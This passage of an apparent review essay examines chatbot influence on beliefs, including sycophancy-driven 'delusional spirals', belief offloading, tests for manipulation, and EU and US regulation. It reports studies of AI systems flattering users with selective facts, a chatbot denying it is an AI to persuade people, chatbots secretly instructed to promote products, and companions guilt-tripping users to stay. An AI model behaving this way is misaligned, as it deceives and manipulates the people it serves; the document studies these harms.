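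Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that good reasoning doesn't prevent this. A careful reasoner judges each hypothesis by how well it predicts the examples she sees. She eventually settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth if the examples come from the real world. But if the AI picks examples to fit her guess, she settles on that guess instead, because she wrongly treats the examples as independent evidence. GPT-5.1 may have picked such sequences because they continued the pattern, rather than from a learned tendency to please, but the player would be misled either way.

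### False beliefs built up over long conversations

In the number game, the user's guess influences the next example, and the example strengthens her guess. Over hundreds of messages, this could build a belief that neither the user nor the chatbot started with. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such conversations. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion that reflects her current belief, and the chatbot picks one of two new pieces of evidence to tell her. Each piece has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and otherwise supports the false one.

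An impartial chatbot would therefore give her evidence for the falsehood 40% of the time. If she leans towards the falsehood, a chatbot that never lies but always picks the more agreeable fact does so 64% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the two facts supports her view (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). If she trusts the chatbot, each such fact multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so she is 99% sure of it once she has seen 12 more facts for it than against it. When she leans towards the truth, the chatbot favours facts that support the truth, so other simulated users quickly become sure of the right answer.

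Chandra and colleagues told the user exactly how the chatbot might flatter her, but left her to work out how often it did. With this warning, she became deluded much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warned users were worse off with a flattering chatbot that stuck to facts than with one that could also make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to recognise.

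The simulation shows that such spirals are possible, but not how common they are. Its user has no friends, newspapers or other source of evidence. The Human Line Project has collected almost 300 reports of real people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. One man, Allan Brooks, believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him. The reports can't show how many of these people would have become deluded anyway, or how many other users a chatbot has talked out of a strange idea.

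### Handing over the thinking

People can also pick up false beliefs when they stop checking what they are told. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who accept a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. A patient does this if they ask an AI whether to have an operation and book the surgery mainly because it said yes. They would still be doing some of the thinking if they asked for the arguments for and against the operation and weighed them.

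Chatbots may make it seem unnecessary to check what they say. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) starts from the theory that people constantly monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or an obvious motive. Someone who explains tax law fluently usually knows tax law, because it is hard to explain fluently without knowing it. A language model writes equally fluently whether it is right or wrong, and it isn't visibly selling anything, so the usual warning signs are missing. This remains a hypothesis, and Maynard notes that people may learn to read chatbots more carefully, as they learned to distrust advertising.

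Relying on AI may weaken people's own reasoning, but this is less certain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking. Offloading, or handing mental work to the tools, statistically accounted for part of the link. But the link could also arise because people who dislike checking things use AI more. Testing whether reliance on AI weakens reasoning would require randomly assigning people to rely on it or not for months, then measuring how well they reason without it.

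Offloading can also make people better informed. Maynard mentions people who can't afford a lawyer or live far from a doctor, and a mostly accurate assistant is probably much better than what they had. The conspiracy experiments are direct evidence that AI can correct even firmly held false beliefs. Checking every answer would lose much of this benefit. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, a sensible user will stop checking routine answers and will miss the occasional error.

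### One error for everyone

When many people rely on the same few models, they may all miss the same error. Suppose 1,000 shopkeepers each use a different accountant, and each accountant gets 5% of tax questions wrong. On a typical question, about 50 shopkeepers get bad advice, and some of them find out by talking to the other 950. Now suppose they all switch to a model that gets only 3% wrong. The average shopkeeper is better informed, but when the model is wrong, all 1,000 get the same bad advice and can't discover the error by comparing answers. (Real models vary their answers somewhat, so the contrast would be less stark.) But the company can correct the model for everyone at once, which no one could do with 1,000 accountants.

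Slants can spread in the same way. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI could make people's beliefs more alike and also reinforce the beliefs each user already holds. The same model could do both, by flattering users who already have an opinion and giving everyone else the same answer. People might then agree more about subjects they had never considered, while moving further apart on the ones they already argue about.

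AI output can also influence later AI systems, because people publish text written with chatbots and developers collect it from the web to train new models. Those models can learn an old mistake as though many people had independently reported it. Journalists and officials who repeat the mistake make it seem better supported. Yang and colleagues hold that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike, but say only that society might split into separate groups of believers. People also come to agree when they all learn something true, so more similar ideas aren't necessarily less accurate. To show that these loops are harmful, researchers would have to trace particular errors from AI output into training data and back into what people believe.

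### How a flattered user is harmed

Suppose the woman with the business plan asks an assistant about it every evening for a month. The assistant praises her energy, lists real companies that succeeded with similar ideas and helps her write a polished pitch. Everything it tells her is true, and she enjoys the conversations. But she invests her savings, and the business fails because too few people want the product.

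Most accounts of manipulation don't cover this case, because nobody pressured her or meant to mislead her. Only the carelessness account might, and it covers too many harmless products to be much help. Asking what she would choose on reflection works better, because she would presumably have wanted an honest opinion. But if the business had survived by luck, she might later have been grateful for the flattery.

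Looking only at whether harm resulted is no better, because sound plans fail too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how damage to shared knowledge accumulates even when no single AI system causes much of it. The same idea explains why a reviewer could find nothing seriously wrong in any one of her conversations, but it doesn't explain what is accumulating.

Epistemic harm fits best, because the assistant made her worse at judging her own plan. Suppose, using invented figures, that she gives the plan a 30% chance of being good and believes the assistant praises 95% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. After hearing its praise, she should raise her estimate to 58%. If it actually praises 90% of bad plans, its praise is almost no evidence, and her estimate should be only 31%. The harm occurred when she became too confident, before she invested anything. A kind friend's praise does less damage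 because people expect friends to be kind, whereas participants in the conflict experiments often described flattering models as "objective" or "honest".

The calculation leaves out the benefits of encouragement. A nervous founder might give up a promising plan without it, and some ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) say the chatbot's validation improved their mental health. Others lost confidence in their work when they realised the praise had meant nothing. An assistant could encourage the woman to keep going while telling her plainly that she hasn't found enough customers, but the ratings for the accuracy-first chatbot suggest that many users would like this approach less.

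## Why no single test separates harmful from harmless influence

The accounts of manipulation don't sort every case correctly, and neither does asking what people would choose on reflection. Five arguments suggest that no better test exists, although each has a premise that one can reasonably reject.

### Gradual steps

A soft-drink company shows everyone the same advert of friends on a beach. It then makes a version for students in exam season, and another for one student, Maya, with her favourite band on the soundtrack. The last version reaches Maya at eleven at night, a minute after she messages a friend that she failed her exam, and shows one friend comforting another over a cold drink.

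1. The beach advert is acceptable.
2. The advert timed to Maya's distress is manipulative.
3. A series of small changes leads from one to the other, and no single change is big enough to justify a line.
4. So any line between them is arbitrary.

The claim that no single change matters is the weakest. Using Maya's distress looks like a change that matters, because it exploits a weakness she doesn't know the company can see. But the drinks company could reach that point in smaller steps. It could start by timing its adverts to the hour, as pizza shops do when they advertise at six o'clock because people are hungry, and hardly anyone objects to that. It could then add the exam timetable, and only later read her messages.

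A better objection is that a somewhat arbitrary line can still be justified. A town may be safer with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour than with none, even though driving at 31 is barely more dangerous than driving at 30. Similarly, a regulator could ban adverts based on private messages without claiming that manipulation begins exactly there.

The effects of influence may also be less gradual than the steps suggest. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and randomly made a fifth of the titles "sponsored". When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was also told to promote them, the figure was 61.2%. Despite this jump,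 the instruction to promote may not be a clear place to draw a line, because the figure was 40.7% when the chatbot was told to promote the books subtly, and milder instructions could presumably fill the rest of the gap.

### No neutral baseline

1. Every way of presenting a choice influences what people choose.
2. To call an influence a distortion, one has to compare the result with an undistorted choice.
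3. Since no presentation is neutral, only a standard of good choice can identify the undistorted one.
4. People reasonably disagree about that standard.
5. So no test can identify distortion without taking sides.

A chatbot can influence people even when it declines to give advice. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), three language models discussed dilemmas with participants without recommending a choice. Participants' values still shifted temporarily towards more personal concerns, but they rated the conversations favourably, and their ratings did not reveal the shift.

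One possible test is what the person herself would prefer if she were free of bias. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this conflicts with behavioural economists' finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI system may move someone's preferences away from where a reference system would have taken them. But somebody has to choose the reference system, and the paper accepts that the appropriate one varies with culture and personal development.

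Another possible baseline is influence that nobody designed. In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) doubt that this baseline always helps. They imagine Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can predict what customers will buy under any layout. If she leaves an accidental layout alone, she is still choosing its effects, so they see little moral difference between leaving it and rearranging it. A novice who understands only one trick is easier to blame for using it, because he could have avoided steering anyone. AI companies that test how their models affect people are in Carolyn's position. But the argument doesn't establish which layout she should choose.

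The book experiment suggests a better objection because its baseline didn't depend on a standard of good choice. The researchers picked the sponsored titles at random, so readers choosing on merit would have picked one about 20% of the time. The actual rate was 61.2%, which shows steering regardless of what people ought to read. This method works when testers can compare a chatbot with and without a particular instruction, but it can't show whether a model's ordinary habits, such as moving people towards personal concerns, are a distortion.

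### Changed judges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would afterwards judge that it made them better off. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tests this proposal with the example of someone who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting a child, and he comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, although the government changed the values he uses to judge it.

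1. Influence can change people's values.
2. People judge past influence by the values they have now.
3. So they may approve of an influence only because it worked.
4. So their approval doesn't show that the influence was acceptable.

Chatbots may already be able to change values on a small scale. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then had a chatbot try to change their ratings. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. The study was small. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle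 of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers' further checks ruled out drift as the explanation.

The argument is much weaker when the influence doesn't change people's values. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes cases where a nudge shapes later preferences from those where people already had clear preferences or wanted help with self-control. A driver who wanted to reach the airport can reliably say afterwards whether the road signs helped. For life-changing decisions, Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test may give no single answer, because people might be happy either way.

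Asking people beforehand as well as afterwards would rule out the adoption nudge, but it would also rule out a teacher winning over a pupil who never wanted to read poetry. Asking in advance about the method instead of the result may work better. The pupil might agree to let a teacher try to interest him in new things, but few people would agree to an adviser with secret instructions.

### The same technique for opposite ends

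A clinic can use fear to get people screened for cancer, and a criminal can use it to sell them fake antivirus software.

1. Fear, warmth and long lists of facts serve both public health and fraud.
2. A test that looks only at technique therefore treats the clinic and the criminal alike.
3. A test that looks only at aims excuses any technique used for a good cause.
4. So neither test is enough by itself.

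Few philosophers would dispute that persuasion with good aims can still use manipulative means. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, gives the example of persuasion meant to improve people's health or learning.

The point about warmth has some experimental support. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people texted a human and an AI daily for a week without knowing that one of them was a machine. Both partners followed a plan based on real romance scams, though the chats stayed platonic. When the partners then asked participants to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", which patients might also say of a good counsellor.

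But the AI also denied being an AI, and a counsellor has no need to lie about who she is. So the weakest premise is that the techniques are the same. They often look different once accuracy is considered. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, 26.5% of the claims were false when a model without safeguards promoted a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. Telling the model to be truthful also weakened the promotion much more than the debunking. Asking participants would not have separated the two, since they rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger.

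Accuracy alone can't separate harmful from harmless influence, because the truthful model still raised belief in conspiracy theories a little. Accurate but frightening adverts could also serve a bad cause, for example by publicising every crime committed by members of one ethnic group.

### Small effects and large sums

Suppose a million people vote, and candidate A would beat candidate B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. A widely used assistant favours B, which raises each voter's chance of choosing B by 0.5 percentage points. On average, 5,000 people switch to B, and B wins by 503,000 to 497,000. The other 995,000 vote as they would have anyway, and nobody can tell which voters switched.

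1. An influence that changes each person's chance of voting for a candidate by 0.5 pp does no noticeable harm to any one of them.
2. A test that examines one person or one conversation at a time will therefore pass it.
3. Across a whole electorate, the same influence can change who wins.
4. So such a test can pass influence that does great harm.

Effects of this size are plausible. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions a review in which propaganda and misinformation, often only minutes of television a week, moved vote shares by about one or two percentage points. Such effects are also hard to detect. A simple experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 percentage points, although asking voters about their intentions beforehand would reduce that number.

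The argument is weakest where it infers harm from a change in who wins. An honest newspaper that exposes a bribe may move far more than 5,000 votes, and rival campaigns also push voters in opposite directions. The number of votes moved shows how much is at stake, but not whether the influence was wrong. Still, the argument is a good reason to judge a company's instructions and training as well as individual conversations, because one instruction can slant millions of replies and rival campaigns can't easily cancel a slant they don't know about.

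### Who decides what is true

A company can block false claims such as invented quotations and wrong election dates, but this approach works less well where experts disagree or the evidence is new. In March 2020, American health officials were advising healthy members of the public not to wear masks, and in April they began recommending them. A filter that enforced the official position in March would have blocked the advice officials gave a few weeks later.

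Training a model to be truthful raises the same problem, because its developers have to decide what counts as true. Bengio and colleagues add that such training can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful attempt at truthfulness could lock in society's existing biases. A model could report the range of expert opinion, but someone would still have to decide who counts as an expert.

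Calling speech manipulative is riskier than calling it false, because the speaker can't refute the charge by showing that the facts are right. A government that can punish manipulative speech could punish an opposition party for frightening but accurate adverts about hospital waiting times. This could happen even if moderators act in good faith, because they, like the chatbot users Rathje and colleagues studied, may see bias mainly in those who disagree with them. One check would be to show moderators a version of the message that supports the other side with equally good evidence, and see whether they reach the same verdict.

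### Vague concepts that courts can use

There can be clear cases of harmful influence even if the five arguments are right. Some men are certainly bald, although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Courts use vague concepts such as fraud, negligence and undue influence every day. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Judges can't list every careless act in advance, but they can recognise that a surgeon who leaves a clamp in a patient was careless, and compare harder cases with that one.

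The law of undue influence is especially relevant to AI advisers. If an elderly client gives his house to the solicitor he relies on, an English court can presume undue influence and require the solicitor to prove that the client decided freely. The court doesn't need a complete theory of what makes a decision free. A regulator could similarly ask a company to justify its chatbot's advice when users depend on the chatbot and the company profits from what they choose.

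Vague standards can still support regulation because courts can apply them case by case, but they are much less useful to a chatbot filter. A judge can spend days on one case and hear both sides, and the losing party can appeal. A filter has to assess millions of replies within seconds, usually without knowing the user's circumstances. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks can't yet reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation in AI systems that act for users.

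### Grading influence

Instead of looking for one decisive feature, a reviewer could grade several. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes this approach in its classification of emotional manipulation. It considers hidden aims, exploited weaknesses and personal targeting, among other features, and doesn't require an act to have all of them. Five dimensions cover most of what matters in the test cases:

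- **Accuracy:** whether people come away with a more accurate picture, which true but selective facts can prevent.
- **Disclosure:** whether they understand who is trying to influence them, and why.
- **Aim:** whether the influencer's goal fits with their interests.
- **Ability to leave:** how easily they can refuse, stop or go elsewhere.
- **Vulnerability:** whether the influence works on loneliness, distress, youth or a similar weakness.

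The table grades each case from 0 (little concern) to 2 (serious concern). The grades are rough judgements that another reviewer might dispute.

| Case | Accuracy | Disclosure | Aim | Ability to leave | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-drink advert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-smoking advert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adviser with secret instructions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser with disclosed instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
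| Companion app's plea to stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Endless feed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering assistant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The anti-smoking advert gets a 1 for ability to leave because smokers can't easily avoid a warning printed on the pack. The companion gets a 1 for accuracy because its plea suggests that it will suffer. Grades also depend on the audience. If the drinks company aimed its advert at six-year-olds, its grade for vulnerability would rise to 2.

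Adding up the grades would treat all five dimensions as equally important and ignore how bad the results could be. Most people would probably accept the resulting order at the extremes, with the companion app at the top and the two adverts at the bottom. But a well-meaning friend who lies about a medicine's side effects might score no higher than the disclosed adviser, even though the lie could kill someone. The grades are more useful for showing what to fix. The adviser should reveal its instructions, the companion app should let people leave, and the flattering assistant needs different training.

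Reviewers should base the disclosure grade on what people understand, not on whether a label exists. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat about a policy with a campaign's chatbot. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent notice that it was an AI, which nearly everyone had already realised. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable.

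In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The labels may have done little because they didn't show how the chatbot would argue. Its most effective tactics seem to have been describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them, which a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal.

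### Defences that need a verdict and defences that don't

Some defences depend on judging whether each message is manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a tool that points out manipulative tactics in chatbot conversations, which requires deciding which tactics count as manipulative. Filters that block replies require the same decision and also risk silencing someone. Safety tests that score transcripts require similar judgements. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, class influence as rational persuasion if it respects people's capacity to reason and as manipulation if it circumvents that capacity. Graders will disagree about some transcripts, but a wrong score does less damage than a wrongly blocked reply because researchers can average over many transcripts.

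Other defences give people better information or change what companies and speakers gain by misleading them. A note under a misleading post can supply the missing figure without anyone having to decide whether the author was manipulative. A public record of forecasts rewards advisers for being right, whatever techniques they use to attract an audience. A tool that finds the source of a claim helps readers whether the claim came from a nurse or a fraudster. Someone still has to judge which facts are relevant and which sources are reliable, but readers can ignore a bad note, whereas they never see a reply that a filter has blocked.

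Design rules fall in between, because a regulator or company makes the judgement once for a whole class of cases. If a rule requires companion apps to end the conversation when the user says goodbye, nobody has to judge whether a particular "please don't leave" was manipulative. The rule would also block some farewells that users enjoy, so the regulator or company would have to decide whether to accept that loss.

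## How the law treats advertising, rhetoric and manipulative design

Regulators have enforced consumer law for decades without a definition of manipulation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies two tests to sales practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition. Neither test requires the FTC to show that a company bypassed anyone's reason. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

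Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A judge can decide what would mislead such a person without commissioning a survey. If a seller targets a group such as children, the test under both American and European law is how an ordinary member of that group would react.

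Both systems also tolerate puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no sensible buyer relies on it. In 2000, an American appeals court ruled that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became misleading once Papa John's ran it beside adverts comparing its sauce and dough with its rivals'. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it hadn't shown that the claims affected what people bought. The soft-drink advert from the test cases passes even more easily, since it makes no claims.

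These tests work less well for chatbots. Courts excuse puffery because buyers know that sellers exaggerate, but people in the flattery experiments often described flattering models as objective. A chatbot can also adapt what it says to each user, so the average consumer may never see the message that persuaded a particular person.

### Political speech

American governments can ban misleading adverts for products, but they can hardly ever ban misleading political arguments. A law that restricts political speech because of its content normally has to serve a compelling purpose by the narrowest possible means. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, and lower courts later struck down laws in Ohio and Minnesota against false campaign statements. The EU directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers,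 so it doesn't apply to a political party's arguments.

The law therefore treats the one-sided adviser very differently when it sells pensions than when it argues for a tax cut, even if it uses the same methods. Most of the large persuasion experiments were about politics, where the law offers the least protection. There is a good reason for this difference in treatment, since it protects the government's critics.

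### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) has four elements:

1. **Technique:** the AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. **Distortion of behaviour:** the aim or the effect is to change materially what a person or group does.
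3. **Impaired decision:** the system does this by appreciably weakening people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. **Significant harm:** the decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A case must meet every condition, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. But the manipulation does not have to be intentional, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This avoids much of the difficulty philosophers have with software that has no intentions, although the word "purposefully" in the first condition leaves some room for argument.

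Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It replaces the first and third elements with a requirement that the system exploit this vulnerability, but keeps the elements of distortion and significant harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of what the ban on manipulative AI does and does not cover. An AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, is banned. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The second example shows how heavily the ban depends on harm, since subliminal messaging is perhaps the clearest proposed case of bypassing reason.

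The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to the pleading companion and to two versions of the one-sided adviser, both of which have secret instructions. A court might disagree with some of these judgements.

| Case | Technique | Distortion | Impaired decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser promoting a policy | Probably | Possibly | Probably | Unlikely |
| Adviser promoting a ruinous investment | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
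| Companion pleading with an adult | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Only if it builds up |

The Act's ban does not cover the policy adviser, mainly because changing someone's mind about a tax is hard to describe as significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm to health and financial interests in particular. If the adviser disclosed its instructions, the first element would probably not be met either.

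A companion chatbot's plea typically takes up a minute or two of an adult's time. The preamble allows for cumulative harm, but a regulator would have to show that months of pleading had damaged somebody, and the longest trial of warm chatbots lasted only four weeks. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't protect a lonely adult much either, because the guidelines treat loneliness as something anyone can experience, not as a specific social situation. A plea to a lonely 12-year-old is more likely to break the law, because the article covers vulnerability due to age.

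### Deceptive interfaces and the TikTok case

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks suggested that X had verified an account when anyone could buy a checkmark. Article 25 applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, so it excludes many of the tricks that shops use.

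The Commission's case against TikTok relies on different articles, 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that infinite scroll and other features could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

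In November the Commission added that the For You feed could lead users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). None of the findings is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

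This approach suits the endless feed, where any single video is hard to fault. The Commission can ask what TikTok knew about the risks and what it did about them, without having to find a manipulative video or prove that the feed made a particular teenager ill. Martin reports that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but that investigators found the company had neither analysed them properly nor set up adequate safeguards. The approach's weakness is that companies write the first draft of their own risk assessments, and the requirement for "reasonable" measures leaves much room for dispute.

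### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. A separate list would ban specific tricks in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. The list has ten entries, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

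Another change, which matters more for feeds and companions, is that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law could then apply to tricks that take people's time rather than their money. It might even cover an assistant that keeps subscribers by flattering them, although a regulator would have to show that the flattery was an unfair practice and not just bad advice.

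Addictive design would face milder rules than deceptive design. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions. Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners.

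From the opposite side, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could equally describe reading books or watching television. The second point is largely right, as the example of the gripping novel showed. A ban would need a much better definition, but the vague one is less worrying here because the remedy is mild. If regulators wrongly classify a harmless feature as addictive, the company has to add a switch that contented users can ignore.

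The off switch will probably help people who know they want to cut down, as the time limits in the phone experiment did. The Commission's rejected default would also have reached people who underestimate their use.

In September 2026, the Commission proposed stricter rules to protect children. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of on people. Roeingh points out that companies would have to predict when attachment will turn into dependency,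 and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

The proposal also restricts memory, which is easier to check. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations. This would make companion chatbots less absorbing. The proposal makes an exception for safety, because a chatbot with no record that a minor had mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before would be dangerous.

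### American trials and chatbot laws

American courts have faced the same questions in negligence and deception claims. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, arguing that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and YouTube said it would appeal too.

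A larger case ended without a verdict in August, when Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and strengthen child safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The trial was about whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. This is a more familiar legal question than whether a feed is addictive, because jurors can compare a company's public statements with its internal research. The settlement will probably change how companies behave, but it doesn't establish which designs are unlawful.

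State legislators have begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires them to tell users that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours thereafter, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. California legislators removed an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use.

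A companion chatbot could satisfy the disclosure rules in both states and still write, "I'm an AI, and I'll be so lonely if you go". Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026) addresses this tactic more directly by targeting chatbots that simulate loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to leave.

### What escapes each strategy

Banning named techniques gives companies the clearest rules. They can check a website against the list, and a court doesn't need to measure anyone's state of mind. But companies can invent techniques that aren't on the list, and legislators can't add techniques that also have good uses. The most persuasive chatbots in the experiments relied on long lists of facts, which nobody would ban. A general ban on manipulation would cover more, but it brings back the problem of deciding what manipulation is.

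Requiring proof of harm protects the anti-smoking advert and the stop-smoking chatbot, but it misses harm that is small for each person, like the half-point change that swings an election, and harm that takes years to appear. The Los Angeles plaintiff was 20 by the time her case reached a jury, and she had to separate the platforms' effects from other influences in her life.

Rules for vulnerable groups are politically easier, and companies can check age. But such rules can miss adults who are bereaved, exhausted or lonely. The Digital Fairness Act would partly fix this by recognising any circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. However, its limits on profiling-based adverts and prices for minors apply only when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" whom it is dealing with, and traders needn't collect more data to find out. Requiring traders to check would protect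 more people, but they would have to collect sensitive information about everyone.

Disclosure leaves people free to decide, so it does little harm when a regulator misjudges a case. It works best when people don't know something important. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, what people didn't know was the chatbot's instructions, not that it was an AI. The New York and California notices, which tell people they are talking to an AI, therefore probably disclose the wrong fact. A notice would also do little for someone who recognises a guilt trip and feels guilty anyway.

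### The free-speech objection

Companies and civil-liberties groups object that many of these rules regulate speech. A feed is a selection of other people's speech, much like a newspaper's front page, and a chatbot's reply is all words. If a government can restrict words because they influence people too well, it could also restrict a moving sermon or an effective campaign speech.

Regulators reply that they are restricting how a product works, not which opinions it carries. An autoplay switch, for example, applies equally to socialist and conservative videos. American courts have partly accepted this argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts under its own standards as expression, but did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. The following year, a federal appeals court allowed most of California's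 restrictions on addictive feeds for minors to stand, but blocked a rule about displaying like counts.

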